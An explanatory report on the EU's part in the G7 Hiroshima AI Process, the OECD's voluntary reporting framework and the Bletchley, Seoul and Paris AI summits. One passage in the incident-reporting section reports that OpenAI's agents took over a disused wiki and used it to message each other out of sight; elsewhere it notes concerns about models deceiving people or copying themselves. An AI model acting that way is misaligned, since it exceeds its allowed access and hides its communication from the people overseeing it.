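# The European Union in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD and the AI safety summits

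## The EU's seat in the G7 and the Hiroshima principles and code of 2023

Since 2023 the European Union has helped write voluntary international rules for developers of advanced AI while passing and applying its own binding law, the AI Act. It has worked on the voluntary rules through the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and a network of government bodies that test AI models. The earliest result was a code of conduct that G7 leaders welcomed on 30 October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process.

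The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no founding treaty and works by consensus. The EU has taken part since 1977. Two people represent it at summits: the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the president of the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet. G7 Information Centre (2026) lists both, Ursula von der Leyen and António Costa, among the G7 members at the June 2026 summit. A commissioner can take the seat at ministerial meetings, as Henna Virkkunen did in December 2025. The presidency, which sets the agenda, rotates among the seven countries, so the EU does not hold it. Japan, Italy, Canada and France have therefore steered the G7's work on AI in turn since 2023, and the United States takes over in 2027.

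The EU has a weaker position at the OECD. It is not a member, though most of its member states are. A 1960 protocol entitles the Commission to take part in the OECD's work, so its officials can speak and make proposals in committees but cannot vote.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as models "with systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

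The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these duties. It could not punish breaches in the first year, because its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports. Amendments of July 2026 moved the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Staffing is a more practical limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget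 inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030.

Providers can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is optional, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, whereas any company can ignore the G7's code of conduct without breaking a rule.

### From Hiroshima to the leaders' statement

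G7 governments had no shared idea of AI regulation when their digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, in April 2023. The ministers adopted an action plan on "interoperability", meaning ways for different national systems of AI governance to work together. Japan's Cabinet Office notes in a summary that these systems may differ between G7 members. Three weeks later, at the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May, the leaders asked their ministers to set up a process on generative AI and to report by the end of the year, with the OECD's help.

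The EU was also working on a code with the United States. On 31 May, at a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, promised a draft voluntary code within weeks. Her reason was that the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she said was too late. No separate EU-US code followed, and the G7 took up the task.

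The ministers reached an interim result on 7 September, in an hour-long online meeting. According to the official outline from Japan's Cabinet Office, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要*, they called an international code for AI developers one of the urgent tasks facing the international community. They agreed on an outline of guiding principles as the basis for the code, and agreed to seek views from outside government.

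In the EU, the Commission ran a survey from 13 to 20 October. According to Wiggin's *European Commission invites views on G7 Guiding Principles on artificial intelligence*, respondents could comment on each of the 11 draft principles, say what kinds of organisation the principles should cover, suggest how to monitor compliance and propose new principles. The answers were to inform the EU's position in the G7 negotiations on the code.

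One reply is public in full. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data, wanted an extra principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI throughout its life cycle. Davies, in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, also reports a series of requests for firmer language:

- Public disclosure of incidents after release should be mandatory.
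- Developers should commit to sharing information responsibly, where the draft had them only "work towards" it.
- Labels on AI-generated content should be the default, with any exceptions spelled out.
- Developers should have to show that users understand a system's limits before any liability for misuse passes to those users.

Little of this reached the final text. The list still had 11 principles, with none on affected communities, and the phrase "work towards" stayed in. Other wording became looser. The principle on watermarks and other marks of origin gained the words "where technically feasible". The eleventh principle had covered "data input controls and audits" in the draft. The final version replaces "controls" with "measures" and drops audits, though it adds protection for personal data and intellectual property. The leaders' statement came only ten days after the survey ended, and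 it is unclear whether any reply changed what the EU asked for.

The leaders issued their statement on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Von der Leyen was among those who backed it. On 1 December the digital ministers endorsed a wider package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which has four parts, including the code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) lists the other three as an OECD report on generative AI, the guiding principles and a programme of joint projects. By then the principles came in two versions, one for developers and one for everyone who builds, deploys or uses advanced AI. The second version adds a twelfth principle, on responsible use.

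### What the Commission wanted the code for

All of this happened while the AI Act was still being negotiated. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on it on 8 December, a week after the G7 ministers endorsed the framework.

Commission leaders described the code's purpose in different ways. Vestager had presented it as a stopgap, and Věra Jourová, then vice-president for values and transparency, similarly described it in Kyoto in October as a bridge until regulation was in place. On the day of the leaders' statement, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) instead described the principles and code as texts that "complement, at international level" the binding rules that the EU was finalising. Von der Leyen added that both texts reflected EU values, and she urged developers to sign the code as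 soon as possible, though the leaders had set up no procedure for signing.

If the code was a bridge to the AI Act, it was no longer needed for general-purpose models once the Act's rules for them began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's continued support for the Hiroshima process fits better with the view that the code complements the Act and stays useful for as long as other countries have no such law.

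### The 11 actions

The Hiroshima code takes the principles for developers and adds detail under each. The 11 actions fall into five groups:

- Actions 1 and 2 concern risk. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during release, partly through internal and independent external testing, and then watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. The dangers to consider include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.
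- Actions 3 to 5 concern openness. Developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents with governments, researchers and each other, and disclose their policies for governance and risk management.
- Actions 6 and 7 are technical safeguards: physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and then watermarks or similar means of identifying AI-generated content.
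- Actions 8 and 9 are about priorities. Developers should invest in research on reducing risks and should favour uses that address the climate crisis, global health and education.
- Actions 10 and 11 cover international technical standards and the handling of data, including personal data and intellectual property.

In the code's introduction, the G7 asks organisations to follow the actions while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and accepts that jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". The EU could therefore legislate on the same subjects, and the United States or Japan could decline to, without contradicting the code.

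### How strong, and who checks

That latitude matched real differences between the members. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024) contrast the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill, both designed to apply across industries, with the approaches of Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which leaned towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. The published G7 texts are consensus documents and do not record which government wanted a stronger or weaker code. The question of monitoring was evidently still open in mid-October, when the Commission was asking the public about it. The leaders promised only to develop monitoring tools later, which led to the OECD's voluntary reporting framework of February 2025.

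The best-documented dispute over how strict the rules should be took place inside the EU. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations on the AI Act, the governments of France, Germany and Italy agreed a joint paper on foundation models, the large models on which many AI products are built. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and no sanctions at first. Three of the four European countries in the G7 were arguing for codes in place of binding duties on these models, within weeks of the Commission's statement that the Hiroshima code would complement binding law. The final AI Act instead contains binding duties with fines.

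Critics of the Hiroshima code object that it is vague and has no means of enforcement. Much of the text depends on phrases such as "where appropriate" and "are encouraged to". Habuka and Socol de la Osa classify the code as "soft law", which offers companies guidance but does not guarantee that anyone will follow it. But they find that its principles fit well with the existing rules of G7 members, and they want the G7 to add a shared vocabulary, firmer risk management and ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress.

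The Commission answered that the code complements binding law, but the AI Act was not yet law at the time, and nearly three years passed before the AI Office could fine the provider of a general-purpose model. The answer is stronger now, and the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. It does not protect people outside the EU when a developer keeps a model off the EU market. They have only the code to rely on, unless national law covers the model.

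### The G7 since 2023

To widen support for the process, Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024. This voluntary group of governments that back the principles began with 49 countries and regions, and by August 2026 it had grown to 69 countries and the EU. Members signal agreement with the aims of the process but take on no duty to regulate.

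The Hiroshima process became less of a priority within the G7 for a time. The EU took part in the digital ministers' meeting in Como in October 2024, during the Italian presidency, which developed the reporting framework. In 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders' statement on AI focused on adoption and energy. The ministers' declaration that December placed the Hiroshima process under the heading "Artificial Intelligence for Growth" and highlighted a toolkit to help small businesses deploy AI (G7, 2025).

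Security became prominent again under France's G7 presidency. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the digital ministers named the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities (G7, 2026). They commended the revised reporting framework and announced talks on making methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare. But the wording had changed since the 2023 texts, which promoted "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The ministers in Paris wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI and of a "pro-innovation approach" to risk. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) lists the EU among the G7 members present, but there is no known public record of what its representative said.

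The EU's position at the Evian summit of 15 to 17 June is much better documented. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that days before the summit, the US government barred non-Americans from two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company responded by suspending them for every customer. This made access to American models as pressing for Europeans as the models' safety. On the opening day, von der Leyen compared AI models with aircraft and medical devices, which are tested before entering service (*Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa*, 2026). She asked G7 countries to exchange information and to ensure that the independent bodies evaluating models before release work together. She repeated the aviation comparison on 17 June, at a lunch with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies. Reuters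 reported that she also praised American steps there to make companies act responsibly when they introduce powerful models, and said both sides would benefit if Europeans could use the best ones.

The summit's main economic text, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), did not include her evaluation scheme. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. The statement does not mention testing before release or the Hiroshima process. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a separate commitment by the leaders to "impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models. This is closer to what she had asked for, but it names no body to carry it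 out. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about creating a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The digital ministers' online meeting on 20 October produced only a chair's statement, in which the presidency sums up the discussion. Such a statement commits the other members to less than a joint declaration would.

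春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news report based on the Japanese government's provisional translation, describes the chair's statement on frontier AI safety from the G7 digital ministers' meeting. The French chair divided the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones, into those from security flaws and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and those from misuse by malicious actors. The ministers discussed measures that providers could take at every stage of development, including before release. The chair concluded that G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding risks and incidents and to sharing information about them.

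The chair pointed to existing bodies for the practical work, including the international network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and its reporting framework, and the standards organisations ISO-IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC are the European bodies drafting technical standards for the AI Act. The G7 text therefore names part of the EU's own regulatory system, although nothing shows who added it.

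The statement also includes the option of a dedicated high-level group, which the ministers considered but did not adopt. G7 work that touches on frontier models is split among four groups: a digital and technology group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of financial supervisors' cyber experts, and a foreign-policy group on cyber issues. A high-level group would connect them, especially in a serious, fast-moving incident. The EU took part in the meeting, but 春夏冬 reports the Japanese minister's remarks in some detail and none from the EU, and there is no other known record of an EU contribution.

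Three weeks later, France gathered signatures for a firmer text outside the G7. The signatories of the Paris call of 9 November 2026 cite the Hiroshima process as groundwork and commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Norway and three EU member states (Finland, France and the Netherlands), according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The EU itself was not among the first signatories, but the call remained open to others.

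## The OECD reporting framework and its overlap with the AI Act

The reporting framework resulted from the G7 leaders' promise to monitor the Hiroshima code. It is a voluntary questionnaire, run by the OECD, in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the code's 11 actions.

### From Trento to version 2.0

The G7 asked for the framework in 2024, under Italy's presidency. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March, the digital ministers committed to monitoring the voluntary use of the code, and the leaders backed a reporting framework in their Apulia communiqué that June. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's digital and technology working group then oversaw the OECD's drafting of the framework, with advice from companies, universities and civil society. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested the draft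 between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Four of those countries (Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain) are in the EU. The overview credits the G7 members collectively and does not separate out the EU's contribution.

The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris. The first version had 39 questions, nearly all open-ended. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) presents the new version as simpler and better suited to small and medium-sized businesses. It has 31 numbered questions, but many have several parts, so it is not obviously shorter.

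The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* changed the format more than the length. Respondents now tick boxes as well as writing text, and they state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI. Each question is marked with the roles it suits. New questions cover AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy, and the involvement of government AI safety institutes in a company's testing. Two of the tick-box lists include the EU's Code of Practice as a framework that an organisation may follow.

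### How an organisation reports

An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative that has merged its work with the OECD's) or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations could not report, including the EU member states Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. The EU itself adheres to the recommendation, but it is unclear whether this makes organisations in those three countries eligible.

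The questions fall under seven themes:

1. Risk identification and evaluation: how the organisation classifies risks, decides which are unreasonable and tests its systems.
2. Risk management and information security: its safeguards from design to operation, including cybersecurity, privacy and copyright.
3. Transparency: what it publishes about capabilities, limits and training data.
4. Governance and incident management: who is responsible for risk, and what records the organisation keeps of incidents.
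5. Content authentication: how people can tell that they are dealing with AI or with AI-generated material.
6. Research and investment: its work on safety and on social and environmental risks.
7. Human and global interests: its support for digital education and projects of public benefit.

The organisation fills in an online form, which the OECD estimates takes three to four hours. It leaves out confidential data and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes the report in full and adds the organisation's name and logo to a public list.

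A place on the list does not mean that the OECD endorses the organisation or certifies that it complies with the code. The only penalty is removal from the list, which the OECD can impose on an organisation that has not reported for over a year, has given inaccurate information or has acted inconsistently with its own report.

### Who has reported

The published totals differ because they refer to different dates. The OECD named the first 19 organisations in April 2025, in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, where the list has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice. The OECD's analysis, published that September, covers 20 reports. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November, and the OECD now gives 25 for the whole of 2025. On its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the OECD also says that the September analysis covered all 25 reports, but the analysis covers only 20.

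The OECD received 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. This count does not include the earlier 25. It also reflects a wider target group, since the OECD designed version 2.0 to attract more small firms and companies that only use AI. Organisations can still report, and those that do so by 15 January 2027 will be included in the next full analysis, which originally had a cut-off of 1 September 2026.

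Few of the early participants came from the EU. Bogen and colleagues counted two organisations from Germany, one from Denmark and one from Romania among the 24, compared with nine from Japan and seven from the United States. None was French, so Mistral AI, the best-known European developer of large models, had not taken part.

EU organisations showed more interest in the framework in 2026, at least in their pledges. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch in Paris, including more than a dozen based in the EU, such as Mistral AI, Capgemini and H Company from France and Zalando from Germany. But only 31 organisations worldwide had reported by the end of September, so at least 19 of those that pledged had not yet done so.

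Among the leading American developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to report again, and Amazon, which was not among the first 19 to report, also pledged to submit a report. Anthropic and Google are not on the list of pledges, but they may still have reported again, since a pledge was not required. Meta was not among the first 19 and is not on the list of pledges.

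### What the reports contain

The OECD's main analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), describes its findings as preliminary. It found that developers' approaches to risk varied widely. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards.

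Companies that serve consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had widely adopted watermarks or similar technical marks. Several participants said the exercise had helped them internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what.

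These findings come from organisations that volunteered to describe their own practices. They show what such organisations are willing to state publicly, but not how the whole industry behaves or whether the code changed anything.

The first detailed results from version 2.0 concern AI agents. *Governing agentic AI*, an OECD post of 1 December 2026 by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how agents fit into their wider risk management. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. That is low, given that the damage an agent can do depends largely on what it has access to. One of the eight has fewer than 10 employees, so size does not explain why so few do it.

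### General, hard to compare and unchecked

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports from 2025, received 110 survey responses and conducted interviews. They concluded that most answers in the reports were too general to verify. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave results such as error rates. Most did not distinguish measures already in place from planned ones. The answers were general partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without explaining how it did X.

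The reports were also difficult to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered a whole company, 10 mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused more on specific models. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave short answers with links to their own documents, which they can change at any time.

Evidence on incident reporting supports the complaint. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists none for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all filed Hiroshima reports that spring, using a questionnaire that included several questions about incidents.

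Version 2.0 addresses part of this criticism. Tick boxes let readers count how many organisations report a given practice, as the figures on agents show, and organisations can still explain their answers in free text. The division by role addresses another of the study's recommendations. But a ticked box is no easier to verify than a written answer. Bogen and colleagues also wanted organisations to disclose whether an outside auditor had checked any part of a report, and the new questionnaire has no question about this.

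Participants asked the OECD for clearer guidance and simpler forms but strongly opposed any ranking of reports, which they said could penalise honesty and discourage participation. The objection has some merit, since a company that admits a weakness in a voluntary report could rank below a rival that hides one. But the absence of a ranking also benefits companies with weak practices, and those with good practices get little credit without some comparison. Participation is already fragile. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had filed a report.

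### How far the questions match EU law

The OECD and the EU define an AI system in nearly the same way, as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect the physical or digital world. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied on a list of techniques instead. The final Act closely follows the OECD's definition, including changes that the OECD made in November 2023, a month before the political agreement on the Act. *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* lists the Act among several laws that the OECD's definition informed.

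In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the Code of Practice question by question. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules cover, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment".

Read literally, "these" means the 80%, so strong or partial alignment applies to about 46% of all the questions. A looser reading is that the 58% refers to all the questions. Eighteen of the 31 numbered questions would be 58%, which favours the looser reading, but no whole number of questions out of 31 gives exactly 80%, and CeSIA may have counted the sub-questions as well. No public copy of the original mapping is known. The literal figure of 46% is safer to use, and on either reading around half of the questions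 are aligned.

The mapping measures only how much of the OECD's questionnaire is covered by EU law, not the reverse. As Ségerie and Salter point out, a company that has prepared documents for the AI Office can reuse many of them in a Hiroshima report. But a company that has only written a Hiroshima report may still be far from complying with the Act, which requires much more detailed technical documentation and risk assessments. Hiroshima reports are also public, while much of what providers give the AI Office stays confidential.

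### A serious incident under each set of rules

The two texts differ greatly on incident reporting. The duties in the last two rows of the table apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

| Text | Who learns of an incident | By when | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Other developers, governments, researchers and civil society, if the developer shares the information | No deadline | Nothing |
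| Reporting framework | Nobody; the public can read about an organisation's general procedures | No deadline for incidents | The OECD can remove the organisation from its list |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The Commission can order corrective measures and impose fines |
| Code of Practice | The same authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The Commission can enforce the underlying duty in the Act |

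Version 2.0 of the framework turns the Hiroshima code's loose wording on sharing information into a question about whether an organisation has mechanisms to receive or share incident reports, and organisations may answer "No". Further questions cover who can use those mechanisms and what internal records the organisation keeps, but none asks for a list of past incidents.

EU law requires a report on each serious incident. Under the Code of Practice, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, the provider must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role in them and the root cause. It must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, send a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for at least five years. A provider that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline.

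A case from 2026 tested these rules. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers discovered it. The company then filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

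The case also exposed gaps in the EU rules. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. The Next Web adds that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, which could exclude incidents involving models used only internally. Reporting also depends on the provider noticing the incident.

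The reporting framework would have done even less. An organisation can describe sound procedures in its annual report and then fail to tell anyone about an incident. The OECD could remove the organisation for acting contrary to its report, but it does not check the substance of reports, so someone else would first have to expose the contradiction.

### Whether a report counts in Brussels

Companies that operate in many countries would like to use one set of documents everywhere. An employee of Salesforce, which submitted a Hiroshima report in 2025, argues for this in the OECD's *HAIP transforming transparency from AI compliance burden to competitive advantage*, giving the example of a bank that must either build to the world's strictest rules or keep a product out of some markets. A Hiroshima report would partly meet this need if regulators accepted it as evidence.

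No known Commission document gives a Hiroshima report any weight under the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers that do not follow the Code may show compliance by other suitable means. A provider could therefore include its Hiroshima report among its evidence, but the report would not create a presumption of compliance or excuse the provider from any duty. A post on Futurium, a Commission-hosted platform, recommends reporting as a complement to the AI Act (*Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*), but it is a community contribution and not a Commission position.

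The Hiroshima process may have had more influence on the wording of the EU rules. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites such approaches among its sources. That passage does not single out the Hiroshima code, so the extent of its influence is uncertain.

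To find out how companies were managing risk, the Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act in August 2026 to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Companies do not have to answer any of these questions in their Hiroshima reports.

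EU supervision also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain. The organisations argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission can already fine a company that supplies incomplete information. The OECD can ask for supporting material, but if an organisation refuses, it can do no more than remove that organisation's name from a list.

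## The EU at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits

The main practical proposal at the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was that governments could test AI models themselves instead of relying on what companies disclose. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host largely sets the agenda. None of the declarations is legally binding.

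The EU endorsed the main declaration at all four summits. The Commission negotiates and signs for the EU, but it first needs the agreement of the member states in the Council, where their ministers meet. For the Bletchley declaration, a written vote opened on Friday 27 October 2023, and every member state had approved the text by Monday afternoon, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023).

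### Bletchley, November 2023

The Bletchley summit dealt with "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. Von der Leyen spoke for the EU. Twenty-eight countries also took part, including the United States, China and six EU member states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the attending countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and singled out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop their own risk-based policies and support an international network of safety research. But they accepted that their approaches could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government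 could honour the declaration with or without a law or voluntary code.

On the second day, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, seven other countries and ten companies, including Mistral AI, discussed testing in a smaller group. According to the British chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside experts evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They would share the results with countries where the models would be used, if they could do so safely.

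This arrangement gave the EU a modest role. American companies developed most of the leading models, so the United States would oversee the tests and the EU would mostly receive results. The AI Act's duties depend instead on whether a model is on the EU market. The chair's statement allowed for this by preserving the powers of governments in countries where models are used.

Von der Leyen asked for more than the declaration contained. Her prepared text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), compared AI with aviation, where the industry makes errors public and follows them up, as she would again in Evian in 2026. She proposed a system with four pillars:

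- independent scientists with public funding and access to supercomputers, so that they can evaluate AI systems;
- internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing safety;
- reporting and follow-up of every significant incident that errors or misuse cause;
- an international system of alerts from "trusted flaggers".

She also wanted binding rules, and powers for public authorities to intervene where companies' self-regulation fails. The AI Act was then in the last weeks of negotiation, and she said the talks included a possible European AI Office that would oversee the most advanced models along the lines of the four pillars, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She added that it should have "a global vocation" and cooperate with the new British and American AI safety institutes. The Commission set up the office in 2024 and gave it a unit dedicated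 to safety, as the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted after the Seoul summit.

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report. A British government statement to the UK Parliament describes the plan for a "State of the Science" review of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The review became the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in an interim version before the Seoul summit and in full before the Paris summit. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated the members of its expert advisory panel, and the EU chose Juha Heikkilä, a Commission adviser on AI. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and his writing team decide the content. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies.

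### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. On 21 May, leaders approved the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on cooperation in safety science. The EU and ten countries, including France, Germany and Italy, joined both texts. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted a longer statement. France, Germany and Italy backed this one too, along with the Netherlands and Spain. Ireland and China did not, although both had backed the Bletchley declaration.

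The leaders at Seoul described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", which widened the agenda beyond Bletchley's. They backed the Hiroshima code and the creation of AI safety institutes or "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The mention of supervisory bodies suits the AI Office, which is a regulator, though it is unclear who asked for that wording.

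The ministers were more specific about danger and described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

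The AI Act already contained a different kind of threshold, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Act uses this measure of computing power to determine which providers have extra duties. The Seoul ministers wanted to define when a model is too dangerous, which depends on what it can do, who can use it and how well its safeguards work.

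The Seoul summit coincided with the final approval of the AI Act, which EU telecommunications ministers adopted in Brussels on 21 May. The agenda for the same Council session included the EU's mandate to sign the Seoul texts. The Commission had shown the drafts to the member states on 8 May and revised them after their comments. According to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission could accept late changes only if these did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions". It therefore had no authority to make concessions in Seoul that would have required changes to the AI Act.

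### Paris, February 2025

France, which co-chaired the Paris summit with India, renamed it the AI Action Summit and broadened it to include jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. Von der Leyen attended with two of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné. Preparations took longer than for the earlier summits. The Council authorised the Commission to negotiate in December 2024, and the member states discussed drafts at three meetings in January (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

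The Paris summit produced a joint statement. The version circulated days beforehand, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists priorities such as wider access to AI, less market concentration and lower energy use. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact and a platform for public-interest AI. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to continue work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. The statement does not include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then.

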